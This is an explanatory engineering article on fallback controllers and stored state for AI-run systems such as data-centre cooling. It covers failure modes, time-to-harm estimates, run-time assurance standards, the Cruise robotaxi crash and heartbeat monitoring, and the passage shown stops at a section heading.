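# What takes over when the AI running an automated system stops: fallback programs and the stored memory they use

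## What happens when the governing AI stops

A fallback is whatever controls an automated system when the AI that normally runs it stops. It can be a fixed setting, a simpler program, another AI model or a person. AI systems and other complex programs increasingly run buildings, vehicles, medical pumps, spacecraft and software services, and something has to take over when the program crashes, loses its connection or goes out of service. Autopilots and industrial plants have had fallbacks for decades, and much of the best evidence on how fallbacks fail comes from automatic systems that contained no AI.

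The *governing AI* is the AI system that normally controls the environment. *Switchover* is the transfer of control from the governing AI to the fallback, and *return of control* is the transfer back. The cooling of data centres, the buildings that house computer servers, is among the better documented working examples.

### The parts, as they appear in a cooled data centre

In 2016 Google used an AI system to recommend cooling settings, which data-centre staff applied by hand. Two years later it let an AI system apply the settings directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the later system as it was a few months after launch. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The program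 discarded low-confidence actions, checked the rest against the operators' safety limits, and sent the best ones to the data centre. The local control system there checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

The environment here is the server halls with their air and water. The governing AI sits above the local equipment, which consists of chillers, pumps, fans and the small controllers attached to them. A later trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, shows more clearly how much this equipment can do alone. The trial, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), put an AI in charge of the chiller plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. (Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program improves its choices from the measured results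 of earlier ones.) The AI switched machines on and off and issued setpoints, which are targets such as a water temperature. It did not drive the motors; a controller on the machine worked to hold each target.

In both cases, the fallback was the set of rules that had run the plant before the AI. Luo and colleagues had the building management system, the computer that runs a building's heating and cooling, modified to switch safely between those rules and the AI's commands. Such rules depend on *stored state*, everything a fallback reads from memory: settings, last readings, schedules, maps, learned values, notes and old program versions. A third component, the *monitor*, determines whether the governing AI is present and fit to control. Many monitors check for a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that shows a system is still running.

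Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms. Uncertainty estimation and a two-layer check on commands keep poor commands from reaching the equipment. Continuous monitoring checks for violations of the safety limits, and a violation triggers an automatic failover to a "neutral state", with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The cloud program and the plant stay in constant communication. On-site rules serve as a backup when the system leaves AI control, and a human override takes precedence over the AI's actions.

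Several of these mechanisms protect against bad commands but do little when commands stop arriving. A command filter then has nothing to check, and the confidence estimate is lost along with the program that computes it. The mechanisms that help in that case are those that run on site and can act without a command. Gamble and Gao did not specify what the neutral state consists of or what the plant does if the constant communication breaks, so an engineer copying the design would have to decide both.

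### How operators run such systems in 2025 and 2026

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports growing use of AI to control cooling, with double-digit energy savings, but warns that the figures are hard to compare and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. People still quote Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy as the benchmark, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that it drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments of learned cooling control in general lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

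The basic layout is still a learned model that sits above older controls and adjusts their targets. In Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the model sets the airflow target that the building management system previously calculated from a few measurements. Meta had piloted this since 2021, reported 20% less fan energy in one pilot region, and was extending it to its other existing data centres. According to *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026), the data-centre operator Equinix passes recommendations through a gateway that translates them for the local systems and withholds any that would take the site outside safe limits. The vendor FLUIX AI (2026) announced that TenHats, a data-centre operator in Tennessee, had contracted to keep FLUIX AI's product in continuous autonomous control of cooling, within limits that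 the operators approve. Phaidra (2026), whose chief executive worked on Google's system, sends setpoints to the units that distribute coolant among racks of AI chips, and is extending the method across the liquid-cooled sites of the cloud company CoreWeave.

These accounts come from the companies themselves and focus on savings and guardrails. Benitez explains how the gateway stops an unsafe recommendation but not which target the air conditioning follows instead. Neither Meta's article nor Phaidra's announcement describes a fallback. The investor-research firm Sacra reports that Phaidra's product reverts to a site's original control sequences if the network fails or sensors drift, which is plausible, though Phaidra's announcement does not confirm it. These sites most probably still have the older rules installed as a fallback, but an outsider cannot tell from the published accounts whether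 anyone maintains and tests them.

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that keeps a library of trained control policies, tests each proposed action in a simulated copy of the plant (a "digital twin"), and lets human experts fall back on a conservative policy from the library. In trials on a real cooling system, it achieved energy savings of up to 4.09%. If the library runs on the same servers as the main policy, one crash disables both. Zhang and colleagues also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents confident in AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the fall largely to growing awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to inspect.

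For some emergencies, operators of new facilities use rules written in advance. NVIDIA (2026) describes software for liquid-cooled data centres in which preconfigured policies set the response to a coolant leak based on its location and how many devices it affects. The response can include stopping computing jobs and isolating machines, while the building management system handles power circuits and cooling valves, and none of these steps has to wait for a learned model.

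### Ways of being absent

For the local equipment, the governing AI is absent whenever no usable command arrives in time. This can happen in at least six ways, which differ in how much warning they give, how long they last and what the AI is doing meanwhile.

A crash is the simplest way for the governing AI to stop. The program quits running and sends no more commands. A restart may bring it back within minutes, perhaps without its record of what it was doing.

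When the network fails, the plant stops receiving commands, just as it does when the AI stops, but the AI may still be running elsewhere and computing commands it can't deliver. When the link returns, the AI's data on the plant may be out of date. The loss can also be partial. If a sensor reading was missing from the current five-minute window, the system of Luo and colleagues could fill a small gap with an earlier reading. An AI can therefore govern for a while on partly old data, and the commands that reach the plant look normal.

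An AI can also be too slow, issuing commands for conditions that may have changed. Luo and colleagues needed a decision within one minute of fresh readings. Their program scored up to 100,000 candidate actions in each cycle, and they had to prune the search because it could otherwise have taken too long. The acceptable delay depends on the plant. Phaidra claims an effective response in under ten seconds, so a one-minute delay, which was acceptable in Luo's buildings, would cancel most of the advantage of that speed.

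Sometimes an operator switches the AI off. Google's operators could do this at any time, and the on-site rules then took over. This is the least disruptive case because a person picks the moment, but the previous controller's effects on the environment still last for some time. Luo and colleagues compared the AI with the ordinary rules by alternating them daily in three-month trials. They excluded the two hours after each handover from their analysis so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results.

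An AI can also be running, connected and on time but have no effect because a safety check overrules its commands. In Luo's trials, the building management system could alter a command before passing it to the equipment. The AI's own filters applied 59 constraints to its actions and 24 to the conditions it predicted would follow, and in some cycles no permitted action remained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the existing rule-based controller as the fallback for this case. The engineers traced these cycles to conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. Adding safety rules to an AI can therefore cause the fallback to run more often, which is acceptable only if the fallback is good.

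Finally, a supplier may withdraw the AI when a contract ends, the company retires the model, or a trial finishes. TenHats has its AI under contract, so its cooling depends on a commercial agreement as well as on machines. Withdrawal usually comes with notice, but it is permanent, so a fallback that engineers designed to cover an hour then has to run the site in every season.

### Doing nothing is also a fallback

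If an engineer specifies no fallback, whatever the system does when the AI stops becomes the fallback, and it still controls the environment. A valve stays open, closed or somewhere between. A motor keeps turning or coasts to a halt. A program that expects an answer from the AI waits, reports an error or reuses the last answer it received.

A plant whose fallback is *hold last value* keeps the last command or reading in effect. Suppose the link to the AI fails at four in the morning (the times here are invented), when the cooling load is 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts) and one chiller is running. By two in the afternoon the load has reached 800 tons. The chiller still regulates its water temperature, because that control loop is local, but nothing starts a second chiller, because that command came from the AI. In data from Luo's trials, one chiller used less power than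 two at around 200 tons and more power than two at 800, so up to this point the result is wasted electricity. If the load rises beyond what one chiller can handle, the water warms, and then the rooms do.

The main alternative to holding is a *preset value*, a setting that engineers fix in advance and that applies whatever the last command was. For example, a spring can open a valve when power fails. Either method is adequate if it leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which the environment can stay for a stated time without harm and without the governing AI. The stated time matters because a building may be safe for hours on a mild night in a condition that would damage it on a hot afternoon.

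The *time to harm* is how long the environment can go without adequate control before damage or injury begins. Improving the governing AI can shorten it. Phaidra explains that thousands of AI chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, while a conventional controller responds only after the coolant changes temperature, three to five minutes later. The chips then slow down to avoid overheating. Operators have traditionally allowed for this delay by over-cooling the whole facility, which is wasteful but gives the conventional controller a safety margin. Phaidra reports that an AI that anticipates the heat from power readings makes temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller, and says that facilities can then safely run warmer water. If a site does so and later loses the AI, its conventional controller has less margin than before, unless the switchover also restores the cooler water in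 time.

### Three questions for any fallback

Three questions apply to every fallback, including an accidental one: what it does, what it reads from memory, and how anyone would know if it was wrong.

A fallback's specification has to include its *recoverable set*, the conditions from which it can still keep the environment safe. Luo's AI could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours, a limit meant to prevent frequent cycling. If the fallback has a similar limit and the AI fails just after shutting down a chiller, the fallback may have to manage without that chiller for nearly two hours. In 2018, Google deliberately confined its AI to a narrow operating range for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each expansion requires a new check that the on-site rules can take over from the newly allowed conditions.

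Even simple rules depend on memory because they contain numbers that somebody entered. Some of the constraints in Luo's trials used values that facility managers had picked and that could change later. Stored state is *stale* when it was right when saved but no longer matches the world. A fallback that acts on stale values can do the wrong thing even when it works as designed.

Errors in a fallback are hard to notice because its output has no effect while the AI governs. Developers of AI controllers use the reverse arrangement for testing. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling, describes a planned "shadow mode" in which the existing controller stays in charge while a new AI computes commands from live data. Operators compare the two sets of commands at no risk to the plant. Once the AI takes charge, nobody sees the old controller's decisions unless someone arranges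 to log them. The fallback may then *drift*, meaning that a gap grows between what it was intended to do and what it would do if called on now. The AI may also mask the cause. Luo and colleagues found that their AI had learned to correct for some miscalibrated temperature sensors, so the plant could run well on faulty readings. Fixed rules that take over from such an AI receive the same readings without the correction.

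## Choosing and specifying the fallback

Nobody sees a fallback's mistakes while the AI is running the system, so an engineer has to settle most questions about it in advance. The engineer lists what the AI does, estimates how long the environment can go without each function, chooses a fallback that can take over within that time, and records the choice.

### Listing the AI's functions

A governing AI usually performs several functions, and they rarely need the same fallback. In a cooled data centre, it may set the water temperature, the number of chillers running and the airflow. Operators should also list whatever depends on the AI's output, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Operational technology means computer systems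 that monitor or control physical equipment. Programs that depend on the AI are easy to miss. A maintenance program, for instance, may use the AI's load forecasts and lose them when the AI stops.

Software engineers do a similar exercise. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, a recommendation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, starts from a list of everything a component relies on and the ways each item can fail. A component stops working if it loses a hard dependency but only works less well if it loses a soft one. For example, an online shop's page can still show products and orders if the recommendation system fails. AWS also advises deciding beforehand which requirement to drop when a failure makes it impossible to meet them all. Consistent records may matter most for payments, and availability for a real-time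 application. In a server hall, energy savings would be the first requirement to drop and the temperature limit the last.

For each function, the engineer then notes what the local equipment does when no command arrives, what harm could follow, and how soon.

### Estimating the time to harm

For heat, a first estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Let P be the heat that the equipment gives off, C the effective heat capacity of the hall (the energy that warms it by one degree) and ΔT the gap between the present temperature and the limit. Without cooling, the hall reaches the limit after

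t = C × ΔT / P

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hall produces 1 MW of heat and has an effective heat capacity of 60 MJ per °C. One megawatt is one megajoule per second, so without cooling the hall warms by 1 °C a minute. If it starts at 24 °C and its limit is 32 °C, the time to harm is 60 × 8 / 1 = 480 seconds, or 8 minutes.

Losing the AI rarely removes all the cooling, because the local controllers keep working. If the remaining cooling carries away heat at a rate Q, only P − Q warms the hall, and the time to reach the limit becomes t = C × ΔT / (P − Q). If Q is at least as large as P, the hall never reaches the limit. For the same invented hall, t varies widely with how much cooling remains.

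| Situation | Heat not removed | Time to reach 32 °C |
|---|---|---|
| No cooling, hall at 24 °C | 1 MW | 8 minutes |
| No cooling, hall at 28 °C | 1 MW | 4 minutes |
| Three quarters of the cooling still works, hall at 24 °C | 0.25 MW | 32 minutes |
| Cooling stays at 1 MW while the load rises to 1.2 MW, hall at 24 °C | 0.2 MW | 40 minutes |

If an AI saves energy by running the hall at 28 °C instead of 24 °C, it halves the time available in an emergency. The last row shows what happens under "hold last value" when the load grows.

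The formula assumes that the whole hall is at one temperature, that heat output is constant, and that no heat escapes through the walls. Ignoring the walls makes the estimated time slightly too short. Assuming a single temperature can make it far too long, because air warms much faster than metal and concrete. If the hall contains 5,000 cubic metres of air, that air absorbs only about 6 MJ per degree, a tenth of the assumed total. If all the heat stayed in the air, the hall would reach its limit in under a minute. The real time is somewhere between that and the formula's estimate, and it varies from one row of servers to another. Server fans that speed up as the air warms also add heat. Measuring is therefore better than calculating. Staff can cut the cooling for a minute or two, with someone ready to restore it, and record how fast the air at the server inlets warms.

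The same reasoning applies wherever something uses up a margin at a known rate. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and angled two degrees from its lane moves sideways at about 0.9 metres per second. If it has 0.9 metres to spare, the time to harm for the steering function is about one second.

This time must cover detecting the loss, transferring control, and waiting for the fallback to take effect. If a standby chiller takes five minutes to reach full output, only three of the hall's eight minutes remain for detection and transfer. A technician who lives 20 minutes away can't be the fallback for a total loss of cooling, but could deal with the slower rise in the last row of the table.

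### The choices

Holding the last value is the least abrupt fallback because the output doesn't change at switchover. In a slow process, the last command is usually still about right for a few seconds or minutes. It becomes less suitable with time, and holding it also preserves any mistake the AI was making when it failed. A steering angle that suits a bend takes the car off the road if it is held after the bend ends. Similarly, software can serve slightly old data from a local copy, which AWS accepts for many purposes. Engineers who choose this fallback should also set a time limit for it.

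Engineers can choose and test a preset value in advance. But one number has to suit every condition, so it is often wasteful and sometimes wrong, and suddenly switching to it can disturb the equipment. Whether a valve should spring open or shut depends on what flows through it. The software equivalent is a default setting that ships with the program. AWS warns that someone has to keep such defaults up to date and include them in tests. The two methods combine well. The system holds its last value for a few minutes in case the interruption is brief, then moves gradually to the preset.

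When neither a held command nor a fixed number is adequate, the plant needs a simpler controller that still reads sensors and responds to them. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that robotics engineers have long put separate safety layers around even very good controllers, because sensing is imperfect and small deviations can compound. Aviation has detailed rules for such pairings. The standards organisation ASTM wrote its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, mainly with drones in mind. It covers "run-time assurance", in which trusted components supervise an untrusted function in flight, so that nobody has to prove beforehand that the function always works.

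Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the reasoning behind the current version of the standard, which was still going through ASTM's ballot when they wrote. They trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a controller that engineers can fully verify protects a more complex one that performs better but that they can't verify. The backup may perform worse than the complex function it protects, but it must work safely everywhere that function operates. Each operating point needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function that can keep the system safe from there. If either is missing, the designer must build it or bar the complex function from operating at that point.

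In the invented hall, this rule means that the AI may not run the hall at 28 °C until someone has shown that the older cooling rules can bring it back from that temperature. The threshold for switching over must also lie inside the recoverable set, some way from its edge, to leave the fallback enough room to recover. A simple controller can still be expensive. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the components around an untrusted function need the same level of assurance as the job itself requires, up to the highest level for a safety-critical job.

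A safe stop suits a machine that needs no control at rest, such as a lathe or a conveyor belt. It doesn't suit a process that keeps producing heat or pressure after its controls stop, or a pump delivering a drug that a patient needs. An aircraft can stop only by reaching the ground. One example in F3269 is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center. If the drone crosses a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map, the safety system ends the flight to keep the drone from flying over a populated area. The designers had to decide where stopping is acceptable before they could use it as a fallback.

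A duplicate system is a second copy of the governing AI, ready to take over. It performs as well as the original and covers the most common problems, such as a failed server, but it doesn't protect against faults that both copies share. Input that crashes one copy will also crash the other, and both stop working if the supplier withdraws the model. A different AI model avoids some of these shared faults but has other problems, including with the memory it inherits. CISA says that AI such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. That guidance rules out using such a model as a plant's last line of defence.

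The remaining option is a person, whom F3269 allows to serve as the recovery function. In an example Nagarajan and colleagues give from the US Federal Aviation Administration, an autopilot that learns in flight has an automatic recovery function behind it, and if that isn't enough, the pilot disengages the autopilot or takes hold of the controls. People can handle situations that nobody planned for, but they need time to understand what is happening and lose manual skills when automation does the work. A person therefore suits functions whose failure takes a long time to cause harm.

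The choices for the invented hall might then look like this. The times are rough judgements, apart from the 40 minutes calculated earlier.

| Function of the AI | If no command arrives | Time to harm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the water temperature | Chillers keep the last target | Hours | Hold for 10 minutes, then a preset 18 °C |
| Starting and stopping chillers | The same chillers keep running | 40 minutes if the load rises to 1.2 MW | The site's older rules |
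| Setting the airflow | Fans keep their last speed | A few minutes if one row of servers suddenly heats up | Preset high speed at once |
| Forecasting repairs | No new forecast appears | Weeks | A person plans repairs from the logs |

A duplicate AI could take over after an ordinary crash, before any of the fallbacks in the four rows is needed. The plant would still need one of those fallbacks in case both copies fail.

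### A stop that did harm: the Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road while trying to reach a safe stop. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, compiled a timeline from their reports.

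A car with a human driver hit the woman first, and she ended up in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to the side of the road because its collision-detection system had wrongly registered a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body resisted the motion and made a wheel spin, which put the car into a degraded mode, and it finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over.

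The AI was still running in this case. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and the car was carrying out a response its designers had planned. The choice of action is still relevant to fallbacks. The pullover was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this state is not guaranteed to have the lowest risk available. In this crash, the harm occurred while the car was moving to reach that state. A specification that names only the end state, such as "parked at the kerb", leaves out the movement needed to reach it.

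Staying put can also cause problems. In the months before the crash, stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic and hindered emergency services, and the company had drawn heavy criticism for it. Koopman guesses that this pressure may explain why the cars were designed to clear the lane so quickly. He recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move at all until the system has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone under the vehicle.

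Under that advice, the car stays still unless there is evidence that it should move, whereas Cruise's design moved the car unless there was evidence against moving. Misclassifying the impact and a mapping error both contributed to the movement that dragged her. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to address this behaviour. In the recall notice, which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA quotes, Cruise said that after some collisions the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

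Koopman warns readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, and Exponent's report is heavily redacted. The sequence of events is still fairly strong evidence, because it comes from the car's own data and reflects badly on the company.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Some experienced engineers think that most fallbacks do more harm than good. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, explains in an article why Amazon almost never uses them in distributed systems (services that run across many connected machines). He uses "fallback" only for a different mechanism that achieves the same result. He accepts switching to another copy of the same thing, which he calls "failover".

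Gabrielson's main complaint is that fallbacks are hard to test. The conditions that trigger them, such as several machines running out of capacity together, are difficult to reproduce, so a bug can go unnoticed for months or years until a rare coincidence exposes it. By then the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. The fallback can also fail, or add load to a system that is already in trouble. He also argues that a fallback must be worse than the normal method in some way, or engineers would use it all the time, and he questions switching to something worse in the middle of a failure. He thinks engineers usually do more good by making the normal method reliable.

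His main example is an outage at Amazon in about 2001. The retail website had started showing delivery times for every product, using data from a supply-chain database. The database couldn't handle that many requests, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. They also wrote a fallback that queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, and every web server began querying the database. The load locked it up, and the whole website went down because every server was waiting for an answer. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too.

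Without a fallback, customers would have seen pages with no delivery times, but the fallback turned this minor fault into a total one. The engineers had added the caches because the database could not carry the full load, yet the fallback relied on it to do so. Testing one cache's failure would not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when many caches failed together. No AI was involved, but the same mistake is easy to make with one. Suppose an AI manages ten halls, and each hall's fallback starts a standby chiller. Each fallback works well when tested alone, but if the AI stops everywhere at once, ten chillers start together on one power supply and may trip it.

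Amazon's alternatives mostly depend on how web services work. For example, a service can return an error and let the caller try again. A server hall or a car on a motorway can't do that, because the heat still has to be removed and the car still has to be steered. A physical system therefore always has a fallback, whether or not anyone chose it. Gabrielson concedes the point for the physical world. If an airport's display boards fail, staff must write flight details on whiteboards, which are hard to read and easy to get wrong, because passengers still have to find their gates.

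The argument is therefore a good reason to have few fallbacks in a physical system and to keep them simple, but not a reason to have none. Several of Amazon's methods also work in physical systems. Amazon sends login credentials to its machines ahead of time and makes them valid for many hours, so the machines keep working if the sending system breaks. A governing AI could likewise send local controllers a schedule for the next few hours instead of one setpoint at a time. Where a fallback is unavoidable, Gabrielson wants it used regularly. Some plants can also refuse work, much as software does when it returns an error. If the operators of the invented hall refuse new computing jobs and cut the heat to 0.5 MW, the hall can go 16 minutes without cooling instead of 8.

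### What a written specification contains

A specification for one function can fit on a page. It should state what triggers the fallback, what the fallback does, which stored state it reads, how long it may run, whom it alerts, who is responsible for it, and how it ends. The following example covers starting and stopping chillers in the invented hall, with illustrative figures.

| Item | Entry |
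|---|---|
| Trigger | No valid command for 10 minutes, or air at the server inlets reaches 26 °C, or an operator orders it |
| Action | The site's older rules control the chillers and keep one more running than the load requires |
| Stored state | Start and stop thresholds, the list of chillers in service, sensor corrections; the plant engineer confirms them every month |
| Duration | 72 hours at most, after which operators reduce the computing load |
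| Alarm | A message to the control room within one minute, giving the reason for the switchover |
| Owner | The plant engineer, by name, with a named deputy |
| Exit | The AI has produced acceptable commands for 30 minutes without control of the plant, and the shift supervisor approves |

Writing down numbers lets someone check them against the time to harm. Suppose the AI stops and the load rises to 1.2 MW while cooling stays at 1 MW. The hall warms by 0.2 degrees a minute. The fallback takes over after 10 minutes, and the extra chiller reaches full output 5 minutes later, when the hall is at 27 °C. That leaves a wide margin. If all cooling stops instead, the hall reaches 26 °C in 2 minutes. A standby chiller then needs 5 minutes to reach full output, and by then the hall could be at 31 °C. That leaves only one degree to spare, and the calculation is probably optimistic. The engineer would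 have to lower the temperature trigger, keep a spare chiller running, or cut the computing load at once.

The fallback's trigger should cover bad commands from the AI as well as missing ones. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Several triggers may apply at once, and several fallbacks may act on the same equipment. In the design Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the monitor must therefore select exactly one source of commands at any moment.

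Engineers tend to leave out the duration, which matters most when a supplier withdraws the AI for good. The owner matters because the AI's supplier, the building's engineers and the contractor who installed the older rules may each assume that one of the others looks after the thresholds. The exit condition should keep control from switching repeatedly between the AI and the fallback, a problem that Nagarajan and colleagues call chattering.

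For the Cruise car, the entry for what to do after a collision might have listed "remain stationary" as the action and "remote staff confirm that nobody is under or near the vehicle" as the exit condition. The designers would then have had to think about how the car could get that information.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" AI systems to plan for failure, though only in general terms. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, robustness can come from technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup plan is therefore one permitted way to meet the duty, and the article doesn't specify how fast it must start working or for how long. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to halt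 the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Halting a cooling AI is safe only if something else then runs the chillers, and that fallback usually belongs to the building, not the AI's supplier.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. The new date for stand-alone systems, including AI in critical infrastructure, is 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It is also uncertain which systems will count as high-risk. In a recital to the amendment, the European Union (2026) calls the notion of a "safety component" crucial for classifying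 certain systems. An AI that only saves energy might not qualify as one, even at a site where losing that AI would quickly matter.

F3269 is far more specific, but it is a standard for aircraft. A manufacturer uses it to derive requirements for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and verifies that the system meets them. An appendix gives a worked example of timing and latency. ASTM expects the standard to give authorities a way to accept complex automation that has been hard to certify by traditional methods. Its coverage rule doesn't depend on flying, so it would be useful in other industries.

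CISA's voluntary guidance of December 2025 is the most relevant for plants and buildings. It calls for mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. CISA also advises operators to add the AI's new ways of failing to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. It notes that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment, so an operator can't simply buy a compliant design and has to settle many of the requirements in the purchase contract. CISA suggests asking whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier, and specifying the conditions under which the operator itself can switch off the AI features.

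## Detecting the loss and switching over

Even a well-specified fallback fails if it starts too late. The monitor has to detect the loss of the AI from the signals it receives, and the system has to switch over while the fallback can still handle the situation.

### Heartbeats, watchdog timers and plausibility checks

The simplest check is the heartbeat, a signal the AI sends at regular intervals. If a set number of heartbeats fail to arrive, a monitor marks the AI as absent. This detects a crash, a power failure or a broken link, but can't distinguish between them. The monitor should be on the plant's side of the network, because a monitor in the same cloud as the AI would keep receiving heartbeats after the link to the plant breaks.

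A watchdog timer is a countdown that the program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer restarts the program or starts the fallback. The watchdog can miss a failure if a small, separate routine keeps resetting the timer or sending heartbeats while the part that makes decisions is stuck in a loop. It is safer to send the signal only after the program completes a decision, and to include the time of the sensor readings it used. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) suggest limiting how long the system waits for a controller's output, and running untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash a shared operating system.

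A plausibility check examines the content of a message. In the hypothetical server hall, it might reject any water temperature outside 14–24 °C, or any jump of more than 2 °C in one cycle. This catches garbled numbers and some sensor faults, but not wrong commands that fall within the limits.

| What goes wrong | Heartbeat | Watchdog timer | Plausibility check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | Detects it | Detects it | Has nothing to check |
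| The network link breaks | Detects it if the monitor is on site | Misses it if the timer is beside the AI | Has nothing to check |
| The decision routine hangs, but other routines run | Misses it unless each heartbeat follows a decision | Detects it if only the decision routine resets the timer | Has nothing to check |
| Commands arrive late | Usually misses it | Detects it if the delay exceeds the countdown | Detects it if commands carry a time |
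| Safety filters reject every command | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the monitor counts rejections |
| Commands are in range but wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### A time budget for the hall

Gamble and Gao's cooling AI issued commands every five minutes. If the invented hall worked the same way and its monitor waited for three missed commands, it would take 15 minutes to detect the loss. With no cooling, the hall would reach its temperature limit in 8 minutes. Losing the AI alone wouldn't stop the cooling, but a brief power cut could stop both the chillers and the computer that would have restarted them.

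With a separate heartbeat every 10 seconds, the monitor can detect the loss much faster. The following budget assumes that the monitor acts after three missed heartbeats and that all cooling has stopped.

| Step | Time taken | Hall temperature afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three heartbeats fail to arrive | 30 seconds | 24.5 °C |
| Control passes to the fallback | 30 seconds | 25 °C |
| The standby chiller reaches full output | 5 minutes | 30 °C |

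The total is 6 minutes, which leaves 2 minutes to spare. The temperature trigger in the hall's specification, 26 °C, would have taken 2 minutes to respond, so the heartbeat saves a minute and a half. If the AI runs the hall at 28 °C, only 4 minutes are available. The chiller alone takes 5, so faster heartbeats can't solve the problem, but a spare chiller that is already running can.

The monitor's calculations also take time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), on AI in mobile-phone networks, points out that safety checks get only a fraction of each control cycle, because making and carrying out the decision take the rest. The time budget should also be based on worst-case times. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports a check for a vehicle controller that took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13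 milliseconds at worst. Both fit within that vehicle's control period of 50 milliseconds, but in another system a budget based on the average could be far too short.

### False switchovers

Switching over after three missed heartbeats in a row instead of one takes 20 seconds longer but causes far fewer false switchovers. Suppose the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability 0.001. At one heartbeat every 10 seconds, the AI sends 8,640 a day, so a one-miss rule causes about 8.6 false switchovers a day. The probability that three particular heartbeats in a row all go missing is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The AI sends about 3.2 million heartbeats a year, so a three-miss rule causes one false switchover in roughly 300 years.

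That second figure is far too optimistic, because network losses usually come in bursts. A network switch that takes a minute to restart loses six heartbeats in a row. If it restarts once a month, the three-miss rule produces twelve false switchovers a year. Even if the network loses only one heartbeat in a thousand overall, the rule gives about one false switchover a day when each loss is followed by another half the time. An engineer should therefore count runs of missed heartbeats in the site's own network logs instead of multiplying probabilities. Sending heartbeats over two separate routes helps only if the routes don't share a switch or a power supply.

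The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) discusses Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes control shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground. It supervises a human pilot, not an AI, but the trade-off is the same. One pilot told researchers that a single needless manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. More false alarms are acceptable with lift doors, because reopening them needlessly does little harm, while failing to detect a person can injure someone. In the hall, one false switchover wastes some electricity, but several a day would wear out the chillers and lead staff to ignore the alarm.

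### An AI that keeps sending but decides badly

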